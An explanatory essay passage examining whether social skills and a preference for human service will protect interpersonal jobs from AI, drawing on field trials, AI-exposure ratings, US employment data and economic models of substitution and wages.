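The evidence on voice from these field trials is mixed. Borrowers repaid less after calls from an obviously synthetic voice in 2021 and 2022, while job applicants later gave a more capable voice agent the same overall marks as recruiters. The interviews help fill a gap left by the text-only persuasion experiments, because the AI did at least as well as the recruiters in a setting where it couldn't benefit from typing faster. But its task was to get people to talk, which is easier to do by voice than changing their minds with many facts.

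None of these workplace trials tested video or in-person conversations. The Kai trial compared an AI program with face-to-face groups, but the groups had no measurable effect on anxiety, so it provides little evidence about the value of meeting in person. Nurses, teachers and managers do much of their work in person, so results from chats and phone calls may not apply to that work.

The benefits of a long relationship are easier to document between people. Deming cites Yiqun Chen (2021), who found that fewer heart patients died when the doctor who performed the procedure had worked more with the doctors who provided follow-up care. He also points to agreements that no contract could fully spell out, which people keep because they want to deal with each other again. For example, a supplier may fill an urgent order at a loss because it is counting on the customer's loyalty next year.

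It is unclear how far AI could take part in such relationships. It can keep a record of every conversation, but Deming argues that remembering a chat is not the same as having a mental model of the person. Customers are often loyal to a company, though, and the company can suffer for a broken promise whether a person or a program made it. In the trials of therapy and emotional support, some people formed bonds with an AI as strong as those with human therapists, but they used the same AI for at most 12 weeks, which is short compared with a ten-year working relationship.

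Only one result here spans a full year, and it favours people. Borrowers who first heard from the lender's AI were still slightly worse at repaying 12 months later. But the AI was poor and the call was unwelcome, so this is weak evidence about the relationship a good AI could build with a willing client. Many interpersonal jobs also give people little chance to build lasting relationships. The workers in Taobao's 2024 trial had been in the job for an average of 12.5 months and often handled three chats at once. Any advantage from knowing someone for years will matter more for a family doctor than for these workers.

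## Do forecasts that treat social skill as hard to automate still stand?

Most forecasts about AI and jobs start from ratings, in which experts, workers or a language model score how much of each skill or task AI could take over. Recent ratings usually put empathy and leadership among the skills hardest to automate, and forecasters infer that jobs that depend on them are fairly safe. Few forecasts draw on experiments with fundraisers, counsellors or recruiters.

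### From ratings to a number of jobs

Researchers begin by breaking each occupation into tasks, usually with the O*NET database that Frey and Osborne and Deming also used. They rate how far AI could do each task, then average the ratings, giving more weight to tasks that make up more of the job. With ratings *r* between 0 and 1 and weights *w* that add up to 1, an occupation's exposure is

exposure = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

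Researchers can get a headline figure by choosing a cut-off, calling every occupation above it highly exposed, and adding up the workers in those occupations.

A hypothetical country has 40,000 debt advisers. Under the old ratings, AI can do only their paperwork, but under the new ones it can also do half of their interpersonal work.

| Task | Share of the job | Old rating | New rating |
|---|---|---|---|
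| Paperwork | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| Bargaining with creditors | 20% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Advising and reassuring clients | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Exposure of the occupation** | | **0.30** | **0.65** |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the number of debt advisers counted as highly exposed rises from none to 40,000, although their work hasn't changed. For jobs like theirs, the forecast depends mostly on who rated the interpersonal tasks, and how.

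The choice of rating method can even change whether low-paid or better-paid jobs look more exposed. *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labour agency, compares several measures with wages. Frey and Osborne's scores have a correlation of −0.56 with pay, so low-paid jobs tended to look the most exposed. A newer measure by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, based on whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes, has a correlation of +0.42, so better-paid jobs look more exposed. The ILO brief concludes that the experts behind the early scores underestimated generative AI because they assumed it would remain unable to do most creative and social tasks.

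### Language models as judges of their own empathy

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) stated that generative AI had no potential to substitute for "empathy and active listening". This finding is based on ratings that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave itself on more than 2,800 skills, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2025), the research arm of the jobs website Indeed. For each skill, GPT-4o rated its theoretical knowledge, its ability to solve problems using the skill, and the need for physical presence. It then rated its overall capacity to replace a person, from "very low capacity" to "very high capacity". No skill received the top rating, and 69% received one of the two lowest. The method did not test GPT-4o's ability to comfort a distressed person.

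In December 2025, the World Economic Forum's *New Economy Skills* (2025) put the "potential for AI transformation" of tasks tied to empathy, creativity, leadership and curiosity at just 13%. It is easy to read this as meaning that AI could do 13% of such work, but the body of the paper explains the number differently. Indeed's researchers had sorted nearly 2,900 narrow skills into four categories:

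- minimal transformation, where people's work stays largely as it is;
- assisted transformation, where a person leads and AI helps;
- hybrid transformation, where AI does most of the routine work and a person oversees it;
- full transformation, where AI could work independently.

The 13% figure (12.7% before rounding) is the share of the narrow skills in these groups that could undergo hybrid transformation. The other 87% may include many skills that AI can help with.

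The figure also leaves out speaking, writing and languages, which the World Economic Forum itself calls "human-centric" skills. They belong to a set of skills rated nearly six times as likely to undergo hybrid or full transformation. This split is odd for interpersonal work, because counsellors show empathy and fundraisers persuade largely by speaking. A system that is good with words may already have much of what both jobs require.

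*How GenAI is Rewiring the DNA of Jobs* (Hering and Rojas, 2025) describes how Indeed made these later ratings. GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each rated every skill 15 times on two five-point scales, one for AI's problem-solving ability and one for the need for physical presence. The researchers used the most common of the 30 answers, or the lower one if there was a tie. Human analysts then checked whether the results were plausible.

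Repeating the question shows how consistent the models are, but not whether they are right, since a model could give the same wrong answer 30 times. The ILO brief warns that such ratings reflect patterns in text rather than what happens at work, and that models may exaggerate their abilities but may also play down tasks that need a body or unspoken know-how. The ratings could therefore err in either direction, and only outside evidence can show which.

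The rules for combining the two scales also affect the results. A skill that the models marked as needing a lot of physical presence could not rate above "assisted", even with the top score for problem-solving. Hering and Rojas's counts of skills with each combination of scores show that 897 of the 1,168 skills in the minimal category (77%) had a moderate problem-solving score and would have counted as assisted if they had needed less physical presence. Many of these skills must be manual, so the share for interpersonal skills alone may be different. But "minimal transformation" doesn't always mean that AI is bad at the thinking or talking involved.

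In Indeed's ranking of 52 groups of occupations, customer service is the tenth most open to transformation by AI and sales the twentieth. Therapy is fortieth, and nursing and childcare come last. Construction and driving rank just above nursing, and few people would call them socially demanding, so physical work probably explains more of nursing's low position than empathy does.

Indeed's weights don't favour empathy either, because they come from job advertisements. The World Economic Forum reports that only 5% of US postings mention empathy or active listening, compared with 49% for speaking, writing and languages. Employers may take empathy for granted, but a change in its rating would still barely affect an average built from postings, even for jobs that depend on it.

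The ratings are also changing. In the 2024 assessment, GPT-4o rated no skills as ones AI was "very likely" to replace fully, while the 2025 assessment put 19 in that category. Hering and Rojas confirmed that the definitions of the skills had hardly changed and attribute the rise to better AI. Even the newest ratings come from mid-2025 models, so they are a poor guide to whether a barrier to automation will last for decades.

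### Experts without a test

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relied more on human experts. Its 2026 paper *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares what AI can do in nine areas, including social interaction, with what each occupation requires. According to the OECD, the gap is smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for jobs that need interpersonal understanding, judgement in context, complex decisions and responsibility.

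These results are based on the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which a group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped develop. The indicators relied on formal tests where good ones existed, but there were none for social interaction, so it was rated by expert judgement. The first ratings date from November 2024, so they could not have taken into account the contests with debaters and professional canvassers, which began in October 2025. The OECD planned to start updating the ratings in 2026.

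The OECD also set a demanding standard, which is reasonable for a counsellor: AI reaches a level only if it performs "robustly and reliably" there. The Aarhus chatbot's sessions varied in quality, so it could do well in many conversations and still fail such a standard. A high average score in an experiment can therefore be consistent with a low rating for reliability.

The consultancy McKinsey has a similar forecast. In a summary of a May 2026 report on Europe, McKinsey's *Human skills in the age of automation* calls empathy and leadership "inherently human" and puts them among the skills least exposed to automation. "Influencing skills" are also among the least exposed in its index of about 10,500 skills.

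### Comparing the ratings with the experiments

The low rating for influence is the hardest to defend as a claim about performance, because AI clearly beat professional canvassers in text conversations. No one has yet tested whether AI can find a willing listener or persuade people in person. Those skills are different from making a case, so a forecaster who means them should say so.

GPT-4o's rating of its own empathy also conflicts with Wenger and colleagues' results, in which people found its replies slightly more empathic than human ones. "No substitution potential" is too strong for a skill that includes responding to people in writing, which is how many now seek comfort. GPT-4o may still be unable to replace a nurse, who does far more than write replies.

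No experiment has settled whether AI matches experienced professionals at counselling or bargaining, so the evidence doesn't support confidently rating either task as hard or easy to automate. A middling score for ease of automation, with a wide margin of error, would fit the evidence better than a score of zero.

In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) reassess social intelligence as a barrier to automation. They cite a University of Geneva study in which several language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, while people averaged about 56%. They conclude that the barrier has weakened, but that AI may need further development before it can do work that relies heavily on emotional intelligence. That seems fair, since choosing a good response in a test is easier than calming an angry customer.

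### Barriers that have nothing to do with skill

People may not use AI for a task even when it can do it. Anthropic tried to measure this gap in March 2026 with a metric it calls observed exposure. Its researchers took the tasks that a language model could theoretically speed up and checked which ones people were using its Claude models for at work. Fully automated uses counted in full, and uses in which Claude assisted a person counted half. The researchers then averaged the results for each occupation, weighted by the time each task takes.

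In computing and mathematical occupations, a language model could theoretically speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude's observed use covered only 33%. Anthropic suggests that the models' limits, the law, specialised software and the need for people to check the work all slow adoption. For example, a language model could help authorise repeat prescriptions, but Anthropic did not observe Claude doing so. The data cover only Claude's users, so a low score may also mean that people do the task with another company's AI.

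The barriers to automating interpersonal work differ in what they protect and how long they may last:

| Barrier | Example | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Only a licensed professional may treat certain patients | A change in the law |
| Liability | Someone must answer for a missed suicide risk | Insurance, or rules that make the AI's provider responsible |
| Trust | A client fears that the AI will invent facts | A good record over time |
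| Physical presence | A patient needs washing as well as reassurance | Better robots, or moving part of the work online |
| Cost of adoption | A clinic would have to connect AI to its records | Cheaper software and more experience |

None of these barriers depends on people performing better than AI. If licensing kept every therapist in work for 20 years, forecasts of secure employment for therapists would be right, even if AI became better at therapy in the first year. But a legislature could end that protection with a single vote. A worker choosing a career based on a forecast needs to know whether the forecast relies on a human ability or on a rule.

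### Frey and Osborne's revised barrier

In 2023, Frey and Osborne replaced social intelligence with physical presence as their barrier to automation. They wrote that a task that can be done remotely can potentially be automated. They expected people who can command a room, motivate others and build relationships to do well, because language models have no bodies. To show what presence adds, they cite venture capital investors, who relied more on existing contacts and familiar partners when the pandemic kept them from meeting founders in person.

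The revised barrier fits the experiments better than the original one, since AI's clearest wins came in writing. But nobody has tested it much, and the lack of face-to-face trials between AI and people is not evidence that people would win them.

Frey and Osborne also expected companies to use AI where a mistake would do them little harm. Amazon assigned human managers to big brands such as Nestlé and used AI for smaller contracts, and Walmart was already using AI to negotiate prices with some suppliers. They thought a company would not trust a valuable long-term customer to a system that makes things up. This prediction rests on reliability and reputation, so it could hold even if AI usually negotiated better than people.

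Two of Frey and Osborne's technical expectations have held up poorly. They thought language models might not get much better than they were in 2023. They also argued that these models compete with average people, not top performers, because they learned from huge amounts of ordinary text. In the persuasion experiments, however, AI's average effect was larger than even the best debater's.

Frey and Osborne's most useful warning is that exposure measures based on the share of automatable tasks will be flawed, because employers redesign the work. Engineers replaced gas lamps with electric ones and eventually controlled them from substations, without ever building a robot to carry a ladder and light the gas lamps. A forecaster who had asked which of a lamplighter's tasks a machine could do would have called the job safe.

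Interpersonal work can be redesigned too, so physical presence protects a job only while clients or employers insist on it. Suppose the debt advisers in the example spend 60% of their advising time face to face, and AI can do none of that part. The advising task then contributes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10 to the job's exposure instead of 0.25, and the total falls from 0.65 to 0.50. If the employer closes its offices and moves every appointment to online chat, exposure returns to 0.65 without any improvement in AI.

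### Customer service, sales and care in the employment data

Broady and colleagues compared the forecasts with changes in US employment between 2019 and 2024. They used Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities and an "AI applicability" score. The score is based on 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and measures how widely and successfully people used Copilot for an occupation's activities. The table shows five occupations that involve dealing with the public.

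| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability of automation | AI applicability | Change in employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | 0.40 | −51% |
| Switchboard operators | 96% | 0.35 | −47% |
| Porters and concierges | 83% | 0.40 | −7% |
| Restaurant hosts | 97% | 0.37 | +1% |
| Sales representatives for services | 85% | 0.46 | +14% |

The sales representatives had the highest AI applicability score of the five, and their numbers grew, while employment of telemarketers halved. Both jobs consist largely of persuading people to buy. The contrast fits Frey and Osborne's idea that transactional contact is easier to automate than a lasting relationship, but it may also have other causes, such as people no longer answering calls from unknown numbers. In the same data, employment fell by 25% for advertising sales agents and grew by 29% for personal financial advisers.

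Employment rose by about 4% across the occupations with the highest AI applicability scores and fell by about 1% across those with the lowest. These figures span a pandemic that hit in-person work especially hard, and they end about two years after the release of ChatGPT. They are too early to show much about how current AI will affect employment.

Customer service is the social occupation where AI has gone furthest in practice. Anthropic ranks it second for observed exposure, after computer programming, and The Decoder reports its exposure as 70.1%. Yet TechInformed reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment of customer service representatives will fall by only 5% between 2024 and 2034.

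The link between the two kinds of forecast is weak. Anthropic found that projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for each additional 10 points of observed exposure. At that rate, an occupation with 70% exposure would grow only about 4 points less over the decade than one with none. The bureau's projections also don't provide an independent check on what will happen. Anthropic's researchers note that past projections added little to what extending existing trends would have predicted.

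Anthropic also looked for harm that had already happened. Unemployment among workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations had not clearly risen since late 2022 compared with workers with no exposure, though the method could have missed a difference smaller than about one percentage point. Hiring gave more reason for concern, because the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, though this result was only just statistically significant. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. These comparisons combine programmers with customer service workers, so they don't isolate what is happening to jobs that rely on social skill.

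Hiring Lab reports that the World Economic Forum expects significant growth in jobs for nurses, social workers and counsellors by 2030, and adds that generative AI can offer these workers only limited assistance. But the World Economic Forum also attributes growth in nursing, social work and teaching to demographic change. An ageing population would need more nurses whether or not AI was good at comforting patients, so growth in care jobs would be weak evidence for the performance claim.

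### What a count of jobs can reveal

The number of people employed in a service depends on how much of it customers want, how much of it people provide, and how much each worker gets done:

jobs = demand × human share ÷ output per worker

Suppose a company receives a million queries a year and each worker can answer 5,000, so it needs 200 workers. AI then takes over half of the queries, but customers ask twice as many because help is now instant. People still answer a million queries, so the company still needs 200 workers. Anyone looking only at employment would conclude that AI had made no difference, even though it was doing half the work.

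Something similar happened in US banking after cash machines spread in the 1990s. The number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13, but branches had become cheaper to run, and banks opened so many that the total number of tellers rose for two decades. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time talking to customers.

Cash machines made tellers' social skills more valuable because the machines could not hold a conversation. People sometimes cite this case to show that automation in general has that effect, but the precedent is less reassuring for conversational AI, which competes for the part of the job that cash machines left to tellers.

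Employment can also mislead in the other direction. A company may replace human callers with a less skilled AI because the AI costs a fraction as much. Employment would then fall because human skill was no longer worth its price to that company, not because the AI was more skilled. The Chinese lender used AI callers that collected less than people did.

Pay would measure the value of social skill more directly. Researchers could use wages from after 2022 to repeat Deming's comparison of workers with similar cognitive ability but different social skill. If the pay advantage for social skill had shrunk, that would suggest employers had found a substitute. Growth in that advantage would suggest that social skill still complements whatever AI does, though a shortage of socially skilled people could also cause it.

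Deming argues that comparative advantage would keep people in work even if machines were better at everything. He names the economist Tom Cunningham as a "friendly adversary" on whether this holds if AI is free and can be copied without limit. In the example of Ana and Ben, Ana gains from trading because writing a report takes time she could spend on analysis. If a free copy of herself could do the writing, she would lose no time for analysis and would have no reason to trade with Ben.

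AI is not free, since it needs chips and electricity, so Deming's argument still has force. But comparative advantage guarantees only that people will have something useful to do, and that work may pay poorly. If AI could provide an equally good hour of advice for $2, clients who didn't mind whether the advice came from a person or an AI would not pay a person more than $2.

Displaced workers would also have to be able to move into the jobs that survive. The ILO brief maps occupations as a network, linked by shared skills and by the moves people make between jobs. Analytical, administrative, legal and financial jobs are near the centre and highly exposed to AI, while care jobs are at the edge. That position gives care workers some protection from disruption in other occupations. It also suggests that a laid-off financial analyst would find few established routes into nursing or childcare,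 even if AI never became able to do either job.

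## Could a preference for human service keep people employed?

Even if AI became better than people at every kind of interpersonal work, some customers might still pay for a person. Concertgoers pay to hear a pianist live even though they could stream the greatest recordings for almost nothing. If enough customers felt that way about nurses, teachers and therapists, those workers could keep their jobs.

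### Jobs that outlived their machines

Adam Ozimek of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, lists jobs that machines could have taken over long ago in *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*. In 1895, Edwin Votey invented the player piano, which plays from a roll of punched paper. Hotels and bars still hire pianists, and more than 200,000 people in the United States work as musicians or composers, the highest number since at least 1850. Restaurants have had tablets for ordering and paying since 2013, yet the country still has 1.9 million waiters. Expensive restaurants are the least likely to use the tablets, which suggests that diners value a waiter's attention.

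Waiters and cashiers may have kept their jobs because machines did only part of the work, rather than because customers prefer people. A tablet can take an order but can't carry a plate, and at a self-checkout the customer does the cashier's work. Musicians are better evidence of a preference for human service, since people pay to hear a mediocre band in a bar when they could play a recording of a great one.

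But a job can survive and still employ fewer people relative to the population. A reader commenting on the essay points out that since 1900 the US population has grown more than four and a half times and the number of musicians only two and a half times, so there are little more than half as many musicians per person. Ozimek accepts that some jobs disappeared even though they offered a human touch. Recorded sound put cinema musicians out of work, and factories make most furniture even though some buyers still want it handmade.

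### How cheap goods could create human jobs

In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, explains why demand for human service might grow. He uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them, such as care, teaching, therapy, hospitality, live performance and craft.

As AI makes ordinary goods cheaper, the same income buys more. Imas argues that as people become richer in this way, they spend a larger share of their money on things that involve other people, and jobs shift toward those things. Something similar happened with food. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, because farms became more productive and people can eat only so much. Spending and workers moved to manufacturing and then to services.

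The argument depends on income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by 1% and prices stay the same. If the elasticity is constant at η (eta), doubling a household's income multiplies that item's share of its budget by

2^(η − 1)

A service that takes 20% of the budget would then take about 28% if η is 1.5, but only 14% if η is 0.5. Ozimek suggests that the human touch is a "normal good", meaning only that people buy more of it as they get richer (η above 0). That isn't enough for Imas's argument, because higher incomes alone increase human services' share of spending only if η is above 1, which would make these services what economists call a luxury.

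Imas cites two studies in support. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021) used household data from the United States and India and national data from 39 countries. It found that rising incomes accounted for most of the movement between agriculture, manufacturing and services within countries. Imas puts the share due to income at over 75% and the share due to changes in relative prices at only about a quarter. *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023) found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services.

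Neither study measured whether buyers wanted a human to serve them. For most of the period they cover, many services were labour-intensive because no machine could provide them. A rich family that hires a maths tutor may want company and encouragement for their child, or may just want better marks and be happy to get them from software. We can't separate these motives using either study's data or Deming's wage data.

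### The only copy of an art print

Imas has more direct evidence from experiments on exclusivity that people value human involvement. In *Mimetic Dominance and the Economics of Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2020) proposed that people value something more when others want it and can't have it. In their experiments, the amount people would pay for a product roughly doubled when they learned that a random group couldn't get it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't trying to impress anyone.

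Imas and Graelin Mandel then had people bid for physical art prints. They varied whether the description mentioned AI and whether the print was the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made prints and 21% to the value of AI-made ones. Suppose a print of either kind would sell for $10 as one of many. As the only copy, the human-made print would sell for $14.40, 19% more than the AI-made one at $12.10.

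Imas's explanation is that buyers think an AI could easily remake anything it has made. But in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the number of copies didn't matter for the AI print, which doesn't match the 21% in his essay.

Buying a print is very different from being cared for by a nurse. An hour of a nurse's time is exclusive, since no one else can have the same hour, but that isn't usually why patients want it. Imas argues that in care and teaching, a person's judgement, warmth and presence are part of what the customer is buying. That is plausible, but the print experiment doesn't test it.

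### Trammell's Mongolian singers

Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford and the research group Epoch, doubts that such preferences will keep workers' share of national income high. But Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), which he wrote, begins by showing that even a mild preference for human services could do so under some conditions. In one version of his model, a person's satisfaction is

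u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods, *L* is the quantity of human services, and *N* is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods could ever provide, however many there are.

In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction one more unit would add, which is e^(−K/N) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human services. Spending is price times quantity, so with *K* at 20, *N* at 10 and *L* at 1, spending on machine-made goods is 20 × e^(−2), or 2.71, and on human services it is 1 × e^(−1), or 0.37. Human services therefore take 12% of the total. The table keeps *L* at 1 and varies *K* and *N*, whose values are only illustrative.

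| Machine-made goods (K) | Most satisfaction they can provide (N) | Human services' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 12% |
| 40 | 10 | 33% |
| 100 | 10 | 99% |
| 40 | 20 | 6% |
| 100 | 50 | 3% |

In the first three rows, machines make ever more of the same things. People gain so little from another car or coat that they spend almost all their money on human services. In the last two rows, inventors create new products as fast as production grows, so machine-made goods stay worth buying and human services take a shrinking share of spending.

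Trammell thinks history looks more like the last two rows. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, people spend that money on cars and smartphones, and the share that goes to singers is still close to zero. Coca-Cola's original drink has kept its identity and its loyal customers, but its share of US soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%, because other companies kept inventing alternatives.

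Trammell also interprets Hubmer's study differently from Imas. The study found that the rich favour labour-intensive goods at any given time, but that the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, fell as the country grew richer. New technology kept creating uses for machines, and this outweighed the effect of people's preferences. Imas told Patel that the fall in the labour share may not be real, because the accounting rules changed during the period.

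Trammell also argues that many human services require the customer to be there, which takes time they could spend on something else. If machine-made entertainment became far better, people might turn down the human kind even if it were free, just as someone who prefers a driverless taxi has no reason to accept a free ride with a driver. This makes it harder to separate a preference for human service from how well humans and machines perform. A customer may like the idea of a human counsellor but has less reason to spend an hour with a mediocre one if an hour with a machine would do more good.

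In reply, Imas accepts that labour's total share may fall, but he predicts that in rich countries, spending and employment will move towards the relational sector, which will remain a substantial part of the economy. Education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. Imas argues that artisans lost out to factories when most households were too poor to pay extra for handmade goods, so their decline doesn't show what people will want once basic goods are cheap. As a clue, he points to billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and original art.

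In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell objects that today's billionaires can buy only what exists today, so their spending predicts the future no better than a medieval lord's spending would have predicted a modern American's. This is a strong objection to forecasting from billionaires' spending, but it doesn't refute Imas's narrower claim. If human services fell from 20% to 5% of an economy that had grown tenfold, spending on them would still be two and a half times as high as before. The smaller share would matter a great deal for inequality, though, because the owners of machines would receive most of the new income.

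### The price gap and the elasticity of substitution

Whether cheaper AI helps or hurts people who sell human services depends largely on how readily customers would switch to AI. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage change in the ratio of quantities bought when the ratio of prices changes by 1%. When σ is low, customers mostly keep buying what they already buy, even if the alternative becomes much cheaper.

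Suppose people spend 20% of their money on human services and 80% on AI-made alternatives, and the alternatives become ten times cheaper while human services cost the same. The ratio of human to AI spending starts at 20/80, or 0.25. If σ stays constant, the new ratio is

0.25 × 10^(1 − σ)

If σ is 0.5, the ratio is 0.25 × √10, or 0.79, so human services take 0.79/1.79 of spending, about 44%. If σ is 1.5, the ratio is 0.25/√10, or 0.079, and their share is about 7%.

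| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Human share before | Human share after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 44% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 7% |
| 3.0 | 20% | 0.2% |

The same fall in price more than doubles the human share in the first row and almost eliminates it in the last. At 0.5, people buy somewhat more from AI, but it costs so little that they have money left over for human services. At 1.5, they switch so readily that they spend more on AI in total, despite its lower price.

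The example leaves out the effect of higher incomes, which Imas considers more important than relative prices. If human services are a luxury, some of the money people save will go back to them. But when σ is 1.5, that effect would have to multiply the ratio of spending on human services to spending on AI by about 3.2 to restore the original 20%.

Elasticities will differ between services. Dying people may refuse a machine in place of a priest at any price, while callers with a billing question may hardly care who answers. Suppose an economy had two such markets of equal size, with elasticities of 0.5 and 1.5. The human share would more than double in the first and fall by nearly two thirds in the second, so the overall share would rise from 20% to about 26%.

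### What buyers do when the money is real

Nobody knows the elasticity for most of these services. Imas told Patel that economists have no data on it, and proposed asking customers how much more they would pay to have a person do a particular task. A clinic could get better evidence by offering AI and human sessions at randomly varied prices. If clients initially chose the two equally often, and halving the price of AI sessions led them to choose 1.4 of those for every human one, σ would be about 0.5. A ratio of 2.8 would put σ at about 1.5.

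Existing experiments address the question indirectly. In surveys, people say they strongly prefer human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a human. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many studies in which people rated the same painting or piece of music lower when they thought a machine had made it.

The preference is weaker when people have to pay. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a short story, telling some that a person had written it and others that AI had. Those who were told it was by AI rated it lower, but were willing to pay as much and do as much work to finish reading it as those who were told it was by a person.

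In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the preference in a small market for computer games. Participants designed some of the games by instructing an AI coding agent, and AI made others on its own. Buyers stated the most they would pay to play each game instead of a basic version, knowing they might have to pay it. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. In a later study, buyers also offered more for the AI's games than for those by 180 professionals from creative industries.

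Telling buyers whether a person or an AI had designed each game did not reliably change their offers. Across both studies, they offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for human-designed ones when they didn't know the designer, and 6.0 cents more when they did. Human-designed games did no better when buyers were told that their payment would go to the designer. Buyers who weren't told who had designed a game couldn't guess, so the labels provided new information.

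These results count against the idea that people will pay extra for anything a human helped make. But the designers' role was limited, since AI wrote the code for every game, and the buyers never met them. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that familiarity between a particular producer and customer might create a preference that a label doesn't. This may also explain why Imas found a premium for human art, since an original print connects its owner to one artist in a way that a one-minute game does not.

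Music falls somewhere in between. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) found that listeners liked AI-generated songs more than human-made ones but were willing to pay less once they knew AI was involved. The effect came mainly from people listening to pop. In a separate experiment with electronic dance music, the AI label didn't lower listeners' ratings. Perhaps pop fans care more about the singer, but the researchers didn't test this.

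The closest evidence on personal services is that Wenger and colleagues' participants slightly preferred human empathy, while the job applicants in the Philippines mostly picked the AI interviewer when they had a choice. Neither group had to pay more for a human, so we can't infer the elasticity from these results. They do suggest that many people regard AI as a fairly close substitute for a human in a brief exchange with a stranger, the kind of service where the human share would be most likely to shrink.

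### Who would earn what

Human services could receive a large share of spending and still pay low wages. In the favourable case above, suppose total spending is $100, and 20 workers in human services earn $1 each before AI becomes cheaper. Afterwards, customers would spend $44 on human services if the price of those services stayed the same. If AI displaced 80 other workers and all of them moved into human services, 100 people would share that $44 and earn 44 cents each.

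They would probably earn less than that, because so many people offering their services would push prices down. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers would then spend less on human services in total. Forty-four cents would still buy more than four times as many AI-made goods as $1 used to, so these workers wouldn't necessarily be poorer overall. But they could afford less of anything that stayed scarce, such as a home in a popular city.

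Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models what happens to wages after full automation. The model assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Restrepo defines as technology that can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power, or compute. An employer then has no reason to pay a person more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work:

highest wage = price of a unit of compute × units needed to replace the worker

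If replacing an hour of a therapist's work takes 200 units of compute at 40 cents each, no therapist can earn more than $80 an hour. People could keep some jobs because compute has more valuable uses elsewhere, and Restrepo names hospitality and live performance as possible examples. But those workers would earn less than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, since otherwise it would be profitable to automate their jobs.

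As the economy adds computing capacity, output keeps growing while wages level off. If human work is measured in the same units as computing capacity, labour's share of income cannot exceed human work's share of the combined total. If human work is equivalent to 100 units and computers supply another 100, labour gets at most half of income. Once computers supply 9,900, it gets at most 1%.

Restrepo argues that total wages would still be at least as high as before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. He assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is also scarce, people in the zone would have to compete for it with the rest of the economy. Even if total wages didn't fall, some workers could lose heavily while others gained.

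Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for any lack of human touch. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a vastly better AI doctor because it wasn't human. Few would, since they want a healthy child. The assumption is less convincing for a priest or a close friend. If a customer will accept only a person, no amount of compute can replace the worker, and Restrepo's cap on wages disappears. His cap and Imas's hopes for the relational sector therefore depend on opposite assumptions about how closely AI can substitute for a person.

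Imas told Patel that automation eliminated the jobs of American telephone operators between 1920 and 1940. The operators found other work, but it paid less, and many were underemployed.

Extra spending by richer households also doesn't help all workers equally. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* finds that the sectors that grow with income rely heavily on high-skilled and low-skilled workers. Rising and more unequal incomes explain 42% of the increase in high-skilled workers' relative wages between 1980 and 2016, and 210% of the increase for low-skilled workers. The second figure exceeds 100% because other forces held low-skilled workers' relative wages down. A bookkeeper who has lost a mid-level salary would probably benefit less from this spending than a waiter or a surgeon.

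Customers who want a human may also want a particular one. Trammell notes that a few star entertainers could keep up labour's share of income while the typical worker's share collapsed. Care is harder to concentrate because a nurse can look after only so many patients. But if AI takes over most of a job, the human part that remains might employ few people. Imas gives the example of a doctor who delivers the diagnosis and offers support after machines have done the rest. If those conversations now take a quarter of a doctor's week, one doctor could handle them for four, and the other three would be out of work unless patients wanted far more of that time.

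Displaced workers also need customers with money. If most income goes to the owners of machines, demand for human services will depend on what a small group wants to buy. Ozimek proposes redistributing some of the gains and subsidising wages, so that a job worth little to an employer still pays enough to live on. He considers this more a political problem than an economic one. Imas adds that the argument works best for rich countries. Countries that depend on exporting goods could lose that income before their people are rich enough to pay for one another's services.

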